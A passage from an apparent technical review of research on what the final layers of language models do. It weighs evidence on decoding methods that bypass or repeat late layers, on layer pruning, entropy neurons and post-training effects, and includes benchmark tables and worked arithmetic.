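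Deng then scaled down the updates of the last 15% of blocks, all the way to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the pairs fell only from 98% to 95%, but the new errors were concentrated on particular items. Of the third with the largest dips, 11% flipped to the wrong answer, compared with none of the third with the smallest. On a second set of items, about who did what to whom, the figures were 29% and 3%. So the late layers were necessary for only a minority of items. Accuracy on written answers fell more abruptly. In instruct models, it stayed near normal until the late updates were down to 35% of their usual size, and somewhere below that it fell to 9%.

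The two studies don't contradict each other, because each used test items on which its own effect was likely to appear. Halawi and colleagues used prompts designed to produce wrong final answers. Deng's models gave the right final answer on at least 97% of the pairs, so the late layers could have spoiled at most 3% of them but could have corrected any of the rest. Whether a bypass helps depends on how often late layers spoil and correct predictions on ordinary questions, which neither study shows.

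*The Alignment Paradox* offers limited evidence from factual questions that models answered with at least 95% confidence. For each question, it recorded the layer from which the final top token stayed on top. In the post-trained Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the mean for correct answers was 35.35, so the top token must have changed at the last layer in at least 35% of them. A decoder that always read layer 35 would have started those answers with a different token. Some of the changes might be harmless, such as an answer that opens with "The", but many would presumably make a correct answer wrong. An entropy search would probably leave nearly all of the correct answers unchanged, since the last layer gave its top token an average probability of 98%.

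### What the last layers do before any alignment training

If base models already alter their predictions in the last layers, alignment training is not needed to explain why aligned models do. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) studied GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models and proposed four stages of inference. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next layers build up features of the text. From about the middle, neurons that promote particular tokens turn these features into predictions. These neurons are most common at about 85% of the model's depth. In the last stage, called residual sharpening, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them. Lad and colleagues think the suppressing neurons remove leftover features and adjust the model's confidence.

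In Pythia, the entropy of the readout sometimes rises in the final layers instead of falling. Lad and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model is toning down overconfident predictions, and they link it to earlier reports of models switching from a correct token to an incorrect one near the end of the network. GPT-2 and Pythia have had no alignment training, yet their last stage looks a lot like the "perturb" phase that the Qwen team attributes to such training. Lad and colleagues call their stages a hypothesis, and their averages over many tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

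The last layer also changes the residual stream far more than the middle layers do. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (Shibata, Yano and colleagues, 2026) measures this change using the angle between the vectors before and after a layer. It defines displacement as (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine of that angle, and the jump rate as 100 times the increase in displacement from the second-to-last layer to the last. If the cosines for those two layers are 0.9 and 0.7, displacement rises from 0.05 to 0.15 and the jump rate is 10.

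The jump grows steadily during pretraining. In Pythia 1B, the jump rate was 1.03 a fifth of the way through and 11.2 at the end. In OLMo 7B, it rose from 4.94 to 10.3. The number of training steps seems to matter more than the amount of text. Of two small models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the one trained for 200,000 steps had a jump rate of 7.24, and the one trained for 20,000 steps had a rate of 1.93.

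Shibata and colleagues assume that the jump is undesirable, and models they trained with a penalty on it did better on downstream tasks. Their explanation is that the middle layers do too little of the work and the last layer does the rest. If so, skipping the last layer of a model already trained this way would remove work that no other layer does, so their result doesn't support skipping it.

A large change of angle need not change the prediction. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes a mechanism in the final layer that changes the model's confidence but barely changes the ranking of tokens. A few directions in the residual stream (about a dozen of the 768 in GPT-2 Small) have almost no direct effect on the scores the output head gives to tokens. Certain neurons, called entropy neurons, add large vectors in these directions. This makes the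 residual vector longer, and the final normalisation divides by the vector's size, so all the scores shrink together.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 3, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 and an entropy of 0.71 nats. If entropy neurons double the length of the vector, the scores halve to 1.5, 1 and 0. The probabilities become 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, and the entropy rises to 0.95 nats, but the top token stays the same. Doubling the temperature would have had the same effect.

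To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activation, once with the normalisation free to respond and once with its scale held constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference to the effect of fixing 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, so much of their influence passes through the normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirms this with GPT-2 models trained to work without normalisation. These models kept the same entropy neurons, but disabling those neurons changed almost nothing.

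Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which push the output towards or away from common words by adjusting each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Common words are a sensible fallback when a model is unsure. The researchers found that neurons that lower confidence improve predictions when the model is wrong and worsen them when it is right.

This is a serious alternative to the Qwen team's explanation. The team attributes two effects to alignment, a loss of confidence in the last layers and a drift towards generic words, but both have counterparts in base models, where they seem useful on average. The two kinds of neuron would affect Confident Decoding differently. If entropy neurons cause an entropy valley, the earlier layer has the same top token, so moving back to it changes nothing under greedy decoding and acts like a lower temperature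 under random sampling. Token frequency neurons can change the top token, so bypassing them could sometimes bring back a rarer, more specific word, but it should do so in base models too.

Alignment training may still contribute, for example by strengthening neurons that pretraining had already produced. Stolfo and colleagues did not compare models before and after alignment, so their results can't rule this out.

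### Whether entropy falls or rises at the last layer

Tan and colleagues, who developed LED, found that entropy is normally lowest at the last layer. This is hard to reconcile with the large gains reported for Confident Decoding, which needs tokens on which an earlier layer is more confident than the last. There are at least three possible explanations, all of them hypotheses.

The most likely explanation is that entropy rises at the last layer on some tokens even though the average falls. For example, out of 100 tokens, entropy might fall from 0.5 to 0.1 nats on 90 easy ones and rise from 0.8 to 1.1 on 10 difficult ones. The average would fall from 0.53 to 0.20, but the search would still choose an earlier layer for one token in ten. If those ten tokens include the decisions a solution depends on, this could change many final answers.

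Another possible explanation is that LED by default does not apply the final normalisation to earlier layers. *The Alignment Paradox* reports a test that subtracted a fifth of layer 35's scores from the final scores of Qwen3-8B and checked whether 200 correct answers survived. All 200 survived with normalised scores, but only 2 did with "raw" scores, which presumably means scores without normalisation. The corresponding raw subtraction in Mistral-7B preserved 198 of 200, so the effect of leaving out normalisation seems to depend heavily on the model.

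The models may also differ, since entropy does rise near the final layer in Pythia and QwQ-32B. If this rise is more common in the newer models that the Qwen team used, Confident Decoding should do little for most of the models in the LED tests.

One experiment could separate these possibilities by recording the entropy at the last eight layers for every token, with and without normalisation, in a model from each paper. If the valleys appear on a minority of tokens in all models, averaging over tokens explains the conflict. If they appear or disappear depending on normalisation, the conflict comes from how entropy was measured.

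### The same models before and after post-training

The more direct test of the claim about alignment compares a base model with its own post-trained version. Deng did this for nine pairs, using the transplant measure of the wrong-dip. A positive number in the table means the instruct model's middle layers lean further towards the wrong answer than the base model's.

| Model | Instruct minus base | Statistically significant? |
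|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | no |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | no |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | yes |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | yes |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | no |

In the larger Qwen2.5 models, post-training made the late layers more necessary, because they had to overcome a stronger preference for the wrong answer. The late-perturbation account predicts the reverse, at least if these items are typical. In Llama-3-8B, post-training made the late layers slightly less necessary, and the same may be true of Qwen3-8B. Deng concludes that the effect depends on the training recipe rather than on alignment itself. The comparison can't identify which part of the recipe matters, since an instruct model has usually gone through several kinds of post-training.

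Deng also tuned base models on correct answers to this type of item, which isolates supervised tuning from other kinds of training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the transplant measure rose from 0.129 to 0.360 even though the model now answered every test item correctly. In Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 0.230 to 0.378, but in Llama-3-8B it fell from 0.049 to 0.021. So supervised tuning can cause late layers to carry more of the correct behaviour, depending on the starting model. The tuning was brief and used a single type of question, so it was much more limited than full alignment training.

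Another of Deng's experiments best supports the mechanism the Qwen team proposed. Deng trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to reverse their previous preferences, and both learned to do so perfectly. In Llama, the new preference appeared slightly earlier in the network than the original had. In Qwen, the old preference remained in the middle layers, and later layers overrode it. In both models, the weight changes were spread about evenly between the two halves of the network, so looking at the weights alone would not have revealed this difference.

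Training can therefore leave an earlier answer intact and override it only in later layers, as a bypass requires. But this happened in only one of the two models, after training explicitly meant to reverse answers. The override took hold at 64% of the model's depth on average, or around layer 18 of 28, so the old answer would usually be gone by the last few layers, where Confident Decoding searches.

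Reasoning RL seems to make a model's predictions settle in later layers. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* compares layer-by-layer entropy in base models and in the same models after reasoning RL. In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10, but in the RL version it stayed above 5 nats until between layers 15 and 20. DeepSeek-Math-7B showed the same shift.

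The paper also reports results for 16 solutions per problem, sampled from base Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 maths problems and grouped by how late their entropy dropped. Accuracy was 17% in the earliest group and 41% in the latest, which counts against the idea that late processing spoils reasoning. However, the measure is a weak way to judge individual solutions, because it ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

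These curves need some caution because the paper's readout formula omits the final normalisation. If reasoning RL changed the length of the vectors, the entropy curves would shift even if every layer still ranked the tokens as before. Low entropy at layer 10 is also unlikely to mean that the final prediction is already settled, since readouts that early almost never match the final prediction in Qwen3-8B, a different but related model.

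*The Alignment Paradox* measured commitment by the top token instead of by entropy, and its results match the entropy-based finding for only one of two models. After post-training, the average layer at which Qwen3-8B settled on its correct answers rose from 31.6 to 35.4, while Mistral-7B's barely changed, from 27.2 to 27.3. The paper also reports that post-trained models have much lower entropy at layer 16 than base models, the opposite of the shift after reasoning RL. Nobody seems to have established whether the models, the training or the formulas explain these differences.

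### More confident, but not necessarily worse

The strongest evidence in *The Alignment Paradox* concerns how post-training affects the final output. The table shows results for Tulu 3, a Llama-based model, on 22,267 factual questions at different stages of its training. "Confident" means an average token probability of at least 95%, and the last column gives the entropy, in nats, at the first token of the answer.

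| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 3.63 |
| Supervised tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 2.15 |
| Reasoning RL | 24.6% | 3.8% | 1.94 |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common, and confident correct answers nearly four times as common. The share of confident answers that were correct fell from 96% to 87%. Each training stage contributed, so preference training is only part of the cause.

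The paper locates the overconfidence in the late layers. In Mistral-7B, the gap between the scores of the top two tokens stays near zero up to about layer 26 of 32, then grows to more than 4 points within three layers. However, the researchers looked only at answers with at least 95% final confidence, which guarantees a large gap at the end. They also write that the gap grows in the same way in the base model's rare confident errors. Evidently, pretraining already produces this late growth, and post-training makes it much more frequent.

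The prompt format also matters. The researchers removed the chat template, the standard formatting that marks a text as a conversation, and counted confident errors again.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, no template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Their figures don't support their conclusion that changes in the weights account for most of the overconfidence. Removing the template eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral, two thirds in Qwen and 85% in LLaMA. The template enters at the first layer and affects every layer after it, so a model that behaves differently because of it is not simply a base model with altered top layers.

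Some of the paper's tables also contradict each other. In one, post-training lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy on the combined questions from 52.3% to 41.6%. In another, which lists the two question sets separately, accuracy rises on both, from 28.5% to 38.2% and from 45.1% to 59.6%. Confident errors increase in every version of the results, so that finding seems robust. It is unclear whether post-training made the models less accurate, which matters more for the alignment tax.

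### Whether an earlier layer has the right answer

The paper argues that the late changes are not a superficial bias that a decoder could remove. Part of its evidence is that 24 variants of layer-contrastive decoding had almost no success when each was tried on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers. The table shows five of the variants, all with normalised scores.

| Model | Layer | Fraction subtracted | Errors fixed | Correct answers lost | Net |
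|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 31 of 32 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Mistral-7B | 30 of 32 | 0.5 | 7 | 23 | −16 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 0.5 | 22 | 16 | +6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 of 36 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 | 0.5 | 8 | 89 | −81 |

The researchers required a variant to keep at least 97% of the correct answers, which rules out the net gain of 6 answers. The best remaining result is a net gain of 4.

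Contrastive decoding did poorly here, but this result doesn't test Confident Decoding, which removes what the last layers added instead of amplifying it. If the last layers do harm, subtracting an earlier layer should fail too, because it amplifies what they added. Subtraction may also fail for the trivial reason that layer 34 usually shares much of its prediction with the final layer, so subtracting half of layer 34's prediction can push down the right answer along with the wrong one.

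When the models were confidently wrong about well-known facts, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 5 or 6 in the output. For obscure facts, the median rank was 16 in Qwen3-8B and 42 in Mistral-7B. According to the paper, predictions from the intermediate layers don't concentrate on the right answer to obscure questions either. If so, the models probably never learned those facts.

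The intermediate layers contain some information about whether an answer is right. A simple classifier applied to the vectors at layer 24 of Mistral-7B ranks a confident correct answer above a confident error 78% of the time in the base model and 79% after ten rounds of DPO. This signal remained intact, which fits the idea that DPO mainly affects the output. But detecting a doubtful answer does not provide a better one.

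The evidence against recovering facts from earlier layers all concerns short factual answers that the model gave with near certainty. It doesn't rule out errors in long calculations where the model may be capable of every step but still choose the wrong token at one point, with much less confidence.

### The same bypass on the base model

The claim about alignment has a fairly simple test, which is to run the same bypass on the base model. Models such as Tulu 3 are ideal for this because their developers published the versions after each training stage. Every version would answer the same questions with ordinary decoding and with Confident Decoding. The competing explanations predict different results:

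| Explanation | Gain in the base model | After supervised tuning and DPO | After reasoning RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training harms the last layers | none | appears | little further change |
| Reasoning RL harms them | none | none | appears |
| Pretraining already taught them to adjust confidence and word frequency | present | about the same | about the same |

Skipping the last layers may well improve predictions somewhat in the base model and more after alignment. Alignment could then explain only the difference between the two gains.

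Comparing total accuracy would not be enough, because a base model makes more mistakes that the method could fix. Suppose the bypass repairs 60 of the base model's answers and breaks 40, while it repairs 24 of the aligned model's answers and breaks 16. The net gain is 20 answers for the base model and 8 for the aligned model, but 60% of the changes in correctness are improvements for both. Total accuracy could also understate the benefit to a base model that rambles or never states a final answer, because better individual tokens wouldn't raise its score. Giving all versions the same worked examples, without a chat template, would reduce this problem.

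In the closest existing experiment, Halawi and colleagues applied the same early readouts to three base models and their instruction-tuned versions and found a similar benefit in both. Those models are old, the tuning was light by current standards, and the readouts came from much earlier layers than those Confident Decoding uses. Štefánik and colleagues found that the gain from choosing layers in OLMo-3 disappeared with post-training, but their paths rarely avoided the last layers. Neither experiment directly tests the last few layers of a current model, and neither supports the alignment explanation.

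## When bypassing late layers helps and when it breaks the model

The only direct evidence on when Confident Decoding is likely to do more good than harm comes from its developers. There is more research on layer pruning, which permanently removes layers to reduce the computation a model needs, and it shows fairly clearly what breaks a model.

### Removing layers for every token

Pruned models often keep most of their scores on multiple-choice tests. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested whether pruned models can also still reason at length. They removed one to three layers from Qwen3-8B and from s1.1-7B, a Qwen2.5 model tuned on a small set of reasoning examples, and let the models think for 512 to 8,192 tokens before answering.

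As Qwen3-8B lost layers, its MMLU score fell slowly, but its AIME 2024 score was near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. The results for removing a single layer are less consistent. In one comparison, AIME accuracy collapsed immediately, but in the tests with fixed thinking budgets, the model still improved with longer thinking and solved 43% to 48% of the problems at 8,192 tokens, averaged over three pruning methods. With two or three layers removed, longer thinking barely helped. s1.1-7B was more fragile and did much worse after losing just one layer.

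Many of the failed answers were loops, which Wang and colleagues defined as answers containing the same sequence of 30 tokens at least ten times. The table shows the share of looping answers for three methods. Reverse-order removes layers from the end of the model, ShortGPT removes the layers that change the residual stream least, and LaCo merges neighbouring layers.

| Model | Layers removed | Reverse-order | ShortGPT | LaCo |
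|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (10% when complete) | 1 | 53% | 40% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 87% | 100% | 10% |
| s1.1-7B (30% when complete) | 1 | 97% | 83% | 77% |
| s1.1-7B | 2 | 63% | 87% | 100% |

All of these shares are multiples of one thirtieth, so they probably come from one answer to each of the 30 AIME problems, and small differences mean little. Merging layers did far less harm than removing them in Qwen3-8B, but it didn't prevent the damage in s1.1-7B.

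Changing the sampling settings did not solve the problem. With one layer removed from Qwen3-8B, raising the penalty on repeated tokens from 1.0 (no penalty) to 1.5 reduced AIME accuracy from 48% to 12%. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 reasoning examples eliminated nearly all verbatim loops, but accuracy stayed well below the original when two or three layers were missing. In one example, the pruned s1.1-7B kept repeating a single line about divisibility by 17. After fine-tuning, it wrote a fluent solution that relied on a false claim about the remainder of 625 divided by 11, and answered 5 instead of 110.

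Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that this kind of arithmetic failure can appear as early as the first token of an answer. They removed one layer at a time from a Llama model, asked questions like "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and checked only whether the model's top prediction for the first answer token was correct. Removing some of the middle layers sharply lowered accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, removing layer 23 led to many unbalanced parentheses in generated code. Removing some other layers had little effect, including a few early ones in Qwen and a few deep ones in Llama, and summaries of news articles mostly held up when a single layer was removed.

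In a harsher test, they removed a quarter of the layers and then fine-tuned the pruned model on answers from the full model. The table shows what percentage of its original score Llama-3.1-8B kept, depending on which layers they removed.

| Layers removed | Classification tests | GSM8K | HumanEval+ (code) | MBPP+ (code) | XSUM (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last quarter | 90 | 63 | 56 | 25 | 3 |
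| The quarter that changes the stream least | 90 | 76 | 63 | 39 | 75 |

The choice of which layers to remove made no difference on classification tests, but on maths and code tests, removing the last quarter was clearly worse than removing other layers. The collapse in summarisation may be specific to this model, since Qwen2.5-7B kept 60% of its summarisation score after the same cut.

More training recovered only part of the lost performance. When Shrestha and colleagues fully fine-tuned the pruned models on GSM8K's training questions, Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, against 79.3% for the complete model, and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, against 89.4%. They also tested Minitron, a publicly released Llama model whose developers removed half the layers and then trained the rest on about 94 billion tokens. Even after further fine-tuning, it kept only about half of its baseline score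 on GSM8K. The researchers call this result suggestive and do not claim that recovery is impossible. It is also weak evidence about models that have lost only one or two layers.

### What the pruning results mean for earlier-layer decoding

Most of this damage shouldn't occur with Confident Decoding, which runs every layer and changes only the readout. If a middle layer does part of an addition, removing it leaves later layers without the sum, but Confident Decoding still runs that layer. The damage found in the pruning studies is therefore mainly a risk of block skipping.

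Removing the last layer gives exactly the same tokens as running the complete model and always taking the second-to-last layer's readout, because the last layer passes its output only to the output head and no other layer uses the keys and values it stores. The Reverse-order results therefore directly test a crude form of earlier-layer decoding, which reads from an earlier layer at every token, and they suggest that it does badly. With one layer cut from the end, looping in Qwen3-8B rose from 10% of answers to 53%.

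Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, where they removed single layers from Qwen3-8B and measured GSM8K accuracy. Layer 35, described in the paper as the final layer (apparently counting from zero), was among the most damaging to remove, along with layers 6 and 23. The worst removals lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. Switching off certain individual attention heads in layer 35 lowered accuracy by about 60 points, but switching off most of the others had little effect.

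Some of that loss may be due to answer format. Wang and colleagues used a language model as the grader to avoid this problem, and their one-layer results for Qwen3-8B showed a smaller loss.

Confident Decoding depends almost entirely on its selection rule. Its search has to be good because the readouts it switches to break the model when used throughout generation.

### How rare errors add up in long answers

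Suppose a bypass replaces a good token with a fatally bad one at a rate p per token, and that these errors are independent. The chance that an answer of n tokens contains none of them is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an error (p = 1/10,000), about 98% of 200-token answers are free of them, but only 37% of 10,000-token answers are. This matters in practice because Qwen3-4B-Thinking used about 12,000 tokens per answer in the tests of LED.

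A bypass also repairs some answers, but the errors it adds can cancel out those repairs. For example, a model might solve 70% of its problems with ordinary decoding, and a bypass might repair the decisive mistake in 60% of the failures but introduce fatal errors at the rate above.

| | 200-token answers | 10,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previously correct and still correct | 68.6% | 25.8% |
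| Previously wrong and now correct | 17.6% | 6.6% |
| Accuracy with the bypass | 86% | 32% |
| Accuracy without it | 70% | 70% |

The same bypass works very well on short answers but fails badly on long ones, where a fatal error has more chances to occur. Keeping 99% of 12,000-token answers free of fatal errors would require an error rate below about one in 1.2 million tokens.

The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because a reasoning model can notice a mistake and correct it. If it corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 1 in 100,000 tokens, and 90% of the 10,000-token answers have no uncorrected mistakes. But removing layers can weaken this ability too. Wang and colleagues counted how often s1.1-7B checked its own work on AIME problems, ignoring repetitive loops. Removing one layer from the end reduced the average from 2.2 checks per answer to 0.4.

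The results with different thinking budgets are consistent with errors accumulating. AIME and MMLU differ in both length and difficulty, so comparing them doesn't separate the two effects, but changing the budget keeps the questions the same. With more thinking tokens, the full model continued to improve while the more heavily pruned ones levelled off, so the gap widened. Loops and lost arithmetic ability also contribute to the gap, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate per token.

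If the Qwen team let its models reason at length, as developers usually do on such benchmarks, the gains reported for Confident Decoding imply, by the same arithmetic, that the method almost never makes a fatal change that the model fails to correct. This is either reassuring or a reason to doubt the gains. The team could support the result by reporting gains separately for short and long answers. If the gains shrink with length, the method may help less on tasks longer than those in the benchmarks.

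### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

Whether a late layer looks useful also depends on how the test is scored. Song and colleagues removed layers one at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in three ways. Two of them use likelihood, checking which of the given options the model assigns the highest probability to, and the third has the model write out its answer.

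Under both likelihood scores, only the first few layers seemed to matter. On HellaSwag, a likelihood-scored test of common sense, removing some later layers from Llama even improved the score slightly, so a user who ran only that test could conclude that the late layers are useless or harmful. But when the models generated text, removing middle or deep layers also caused large drops in performance.

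An invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose B is the correct option and the model assigns these scores to the next token:

| Next token | Complete model | One late layer removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 |
| "The" | 4 | 6 |

Likelihood scoring compares only the likelihoods of the four letters, so it marks both models correct. In a written test, the damaged model begins with "The" and may never state a letter. To write an answer, the model must also stop at the right point.

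Even a written test can miss some damage. In the single-layer tests by Shrestha and colleagues, removing layer 24 made Mistral 7B ramble after giving a valid answer, but its task scores did not drop.

DeLask improved on TruthfulQA MC1, which compares the likelihoods of given answers, but its gain on GSM8K, where the model has to write a solution, was too small to mean much. The evidence that Confident Decoding helps with generation is stronger, because its reported gains include LiveCodeBench and Omni-MATH, which both require the model to write a complete solution.

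### Autoregressive and diffusion models

Nearly all the models discussed so far are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of blanks and fills them in over several passes, using the context on both sides. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares how well the two kinds tolerate skipped layers.

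They tested Qwen2.5-7B, which is autoregressive, and two diffusion models. LLaDA was trained from scratch, while Dream-7B's developers started from Qwen2.5. They measured the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output vectors and skipped the layers that changed the vector's direction least, but never two in a row. The table shows how much of the original score each model kept, averaged over two maths and two programming benchmarks.

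| Layers skipped | LLaDA-8B Instruct | Dream-7B base | Dream-7B Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102% | 78% | 85% | 85% |
| 4 | 93% | 65% | 29% | 43% |
| 6 | 92% | 17% | 4% | 5% |

LLaDA lost little with six layers skipped, while Qwen was nearly useless with the same number skipped. Dream also did poorly, which suggests that how a model was first trained matters more than how it now generates text. Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to the original training objective, and Dream's layers resemble Qwen's much more than LLaDA's. However, LLaDA was the only large diffusion model trained from scratch that they could find, so something else about it could be responsible.

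The Qwen results are also questionable because the complete Qwen2.5-7B solved only 62% of GSM8K problems in this study, whereas Shrestha and colleagues measured 89.4% for the same model. The prompts or sampling settings evidently did not suit it, and a model that already performs poorly may be more sensitive to skipping. The general pattern is probably still right, since the other pruning studies also found autoregressive models to be fragile.

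These tests don't show that LLaDA can tolerate skipping late layers. The skipped layers were mostly in the first 40% to 60% of the network, where neighbouring layers produce very similar vectors, and the last eight layers changed the vectors most. LLaDA's performance also depended on the spacing of the skipped layers. With eight layers skipped, it kept 94% of its GSM8K score when no two were adjacent, but only 40% when they could be. In LLaMA3-8B, an autoregressive model, DeLask seriously damaged arithmetic just by weakening some updates from layer 4 onwards, so layers that are safe to skip in one kind of model may not be safe to skip in another.

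With four layers skipped, Dream's base version kept more than twice as much of its score as the instruct version did. Like CoLa's shorter paths in base models, this is evidence against the idea that post-training mainly adds harmful updates. It comes from only one pair of models, though, and the paper mentions optimising the choice of layers only for the base version.

### Running the top layers again

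If late layers spoil predictions, running them a second time should make matters worse. Bhattacharjee, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion*, report that it improves results. Their method, EGLR, works on a trained model with N layers and repeats the top s of them at uncertain tokens:

1. Run the model as usual. If the entropy of the final prediction is below a threshold, emit the top token. The threshold is set so that about 5% of tokens exceed it.
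2. For an uncertain token, take the vector that entered the top s layers and the vector that came out of them, and rescale the second to the length of the first.
3. Mix the two, with a weight of 0.8 on the first and 0.2 on the second, and run the top s layers on the mixture.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new output, up to three times in total, and stop early if the prediction hardly changes.
5. Emit the top token of the last prediction.

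The weight on the second vector controls how far EGLR departs from ordinary decoding. At a weight of 0, the top layers receive their original input and produce their original output. The method works only when the weight is small. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, accuracy was 65.0% at a weight of 0.2, 56.6% at 0.5 and 0.6% at 0.9.

The researchers tested eight instruction-tuned models on six maths benchmarks, for 48 model-benchmark pairs. For each problem they ran EGLR ten times, with s from 1 to 10, and took a majority vote over the answers. The majority vote beat greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) in 38 pairs, tied in 7 and lost in 3, by between one and three problems each.

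But this compares a vote over ten runs with a single run, and voting usually helps regardless of why the runs differ. Comparing single runs with greedy decoding is fairer. On MATH-500, the eight models and ten values of s give 80 single-run results. Of these, 29 are better than greedy decoding, 48 are worse and 3 are equal, and the average is a quarter of a point below greedy. Repeating the top layers therefore did not improve the models' reasoning on this benchmark. It produced slightly different attempts of about the same quality, and the gain came from voting over them.

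Voting also works without repeating any layers. The next table compares the options for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500.

| Method | Runs per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 64.6% |
| EGLR, best value of s chosen afterwards | 1 | 65.0% |
| Vote over EGLR runs with different s | 10 | 69.2% |
| Vote over ordinary samples at different temperatures | 10 | 72.6% |
| Vote over EGLR runs varying both s and temperature | 10 | 74.2% |

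Ordinary sampling scores 3.4 points higher than EGLR alone with the same number of runs. Combining the two adds another 1.6 points, but that is only about eight problems in a single experiment, so it is unclear whether EGLR adds anything to ordinary voting.

The paper also gives much higher oracle scores, which count a problem as solved if any run gets it right. These are 81.2% for the ten EGLR runs, 83.4% for the ten ordinary samples and 91.6% for 100 runs that vary both settings. Like CoLa's searched scores, they depend on knowing the answers. Voting over the EGLR runs closes only about 28% of the gap between greedy decoding and the oracle score for those runs.

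Reports that bypassing late layers helps and that repeating them helps are therefore less contradictory than they first appear. EGLR's results don't show that more late processing improves a prediction, so they are not evidence against the Qwen team's account, but they don't support it either. If the top layers did harm at uncertain tokens, a second pass through them should have lowered accuracy by more than a quarter of a point, although the small mixing weight limits the possible harm.

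Perhaps the late layers change the prediction too much on some tokens and too little on others, in which case bypassing them and repeating them would each help, but on different problems. Another explanation is that both methods mostly shift the model's choice at tokens where two options are nearly tied, helping about as often as they hurt. EGLR's single-run results fit this explanation. The gains reported for Confident Decoding would be hard to explain this way unless the reported maximums depend heavily on luck or the choice of settings.

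Running both methods and a random control once on the same problems would help to separate these explanations. The control would add a small random vector to the residual stream at the same uncertain tokens. If it matched either method, the direction of the change, towards earlier or later layers, would not matter.

### Checks before trying a bypass

A user who wants to try a bypass on a particular model can check several conditions on a few hundred problems with known answers:

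- Ordinary decoding performs about as well as other groups report for the same model. If it doesn't, the prompt or the temperature needs fixing first.
- The method leaves the forward pass alone. If it removes or weakens layers, simple arithmetic and bracket matching should still work.
- The chosen token differs from the ordinary one at only a small fraction of positions, mostly where the last layer was uncertain.
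- The model writes complete answers as long as those in the intended use, and loops and answers cut off at the token limit do not become more common.
- More answers change from wrong to right than from right to wrong, on problems that played no part in choosing the settings.
- The gain remains when ordinary decoding gets the same amount of computation, for example by voting over as many samples.

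## What happens to instruction following, style and safety behaviour

Nearly all tests of layer skipping measure whether a model still gets the right answer, but alignment training also teaches a model to follow a requested format, add warnings where needed and refuse harmful requests. If the last layers produce part of this behaviour, skipping them could weaken it, and a skipping rule based on entropy alone can't prevent that.

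The reason is that entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which tokens they belong to. In the earlier worked example, Confident Decoding emitted token B instead of A because the second-to-last layer was more confident. In a proof, A might be a filler word and B the correct symbol. But if a user describes a mole and asks whether it is harmless, A could be the start of "I can't tell from a description" and B could be "Yes". With the same probabilities, the decoder emits B again and drops a caution the user needed.

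Some of the tokens that alignment training makes more likely are ones a developer wants. The abstract of *Deeper is Not Always Better* doesn't distinguish these from the unwanted ones either.

### Confident Decoding outside reasoning

The benchmark site Wizwand lists some results from *Deeper is Not Always Better* outside maths, science and programming: 72.7 on WritingBench, 66.7 on LongBench v2 (questions about long texts) and 90 on AIR-Bench, which the site labels as instruction following. It doesn't identify the model or decoding method behind each score, and it lists no separate scores for ordinary decoding. The results suggest that the Qwen team looked for side effects, but they don't show whether it found any, because each score could be a gain, a loss or the baseline.

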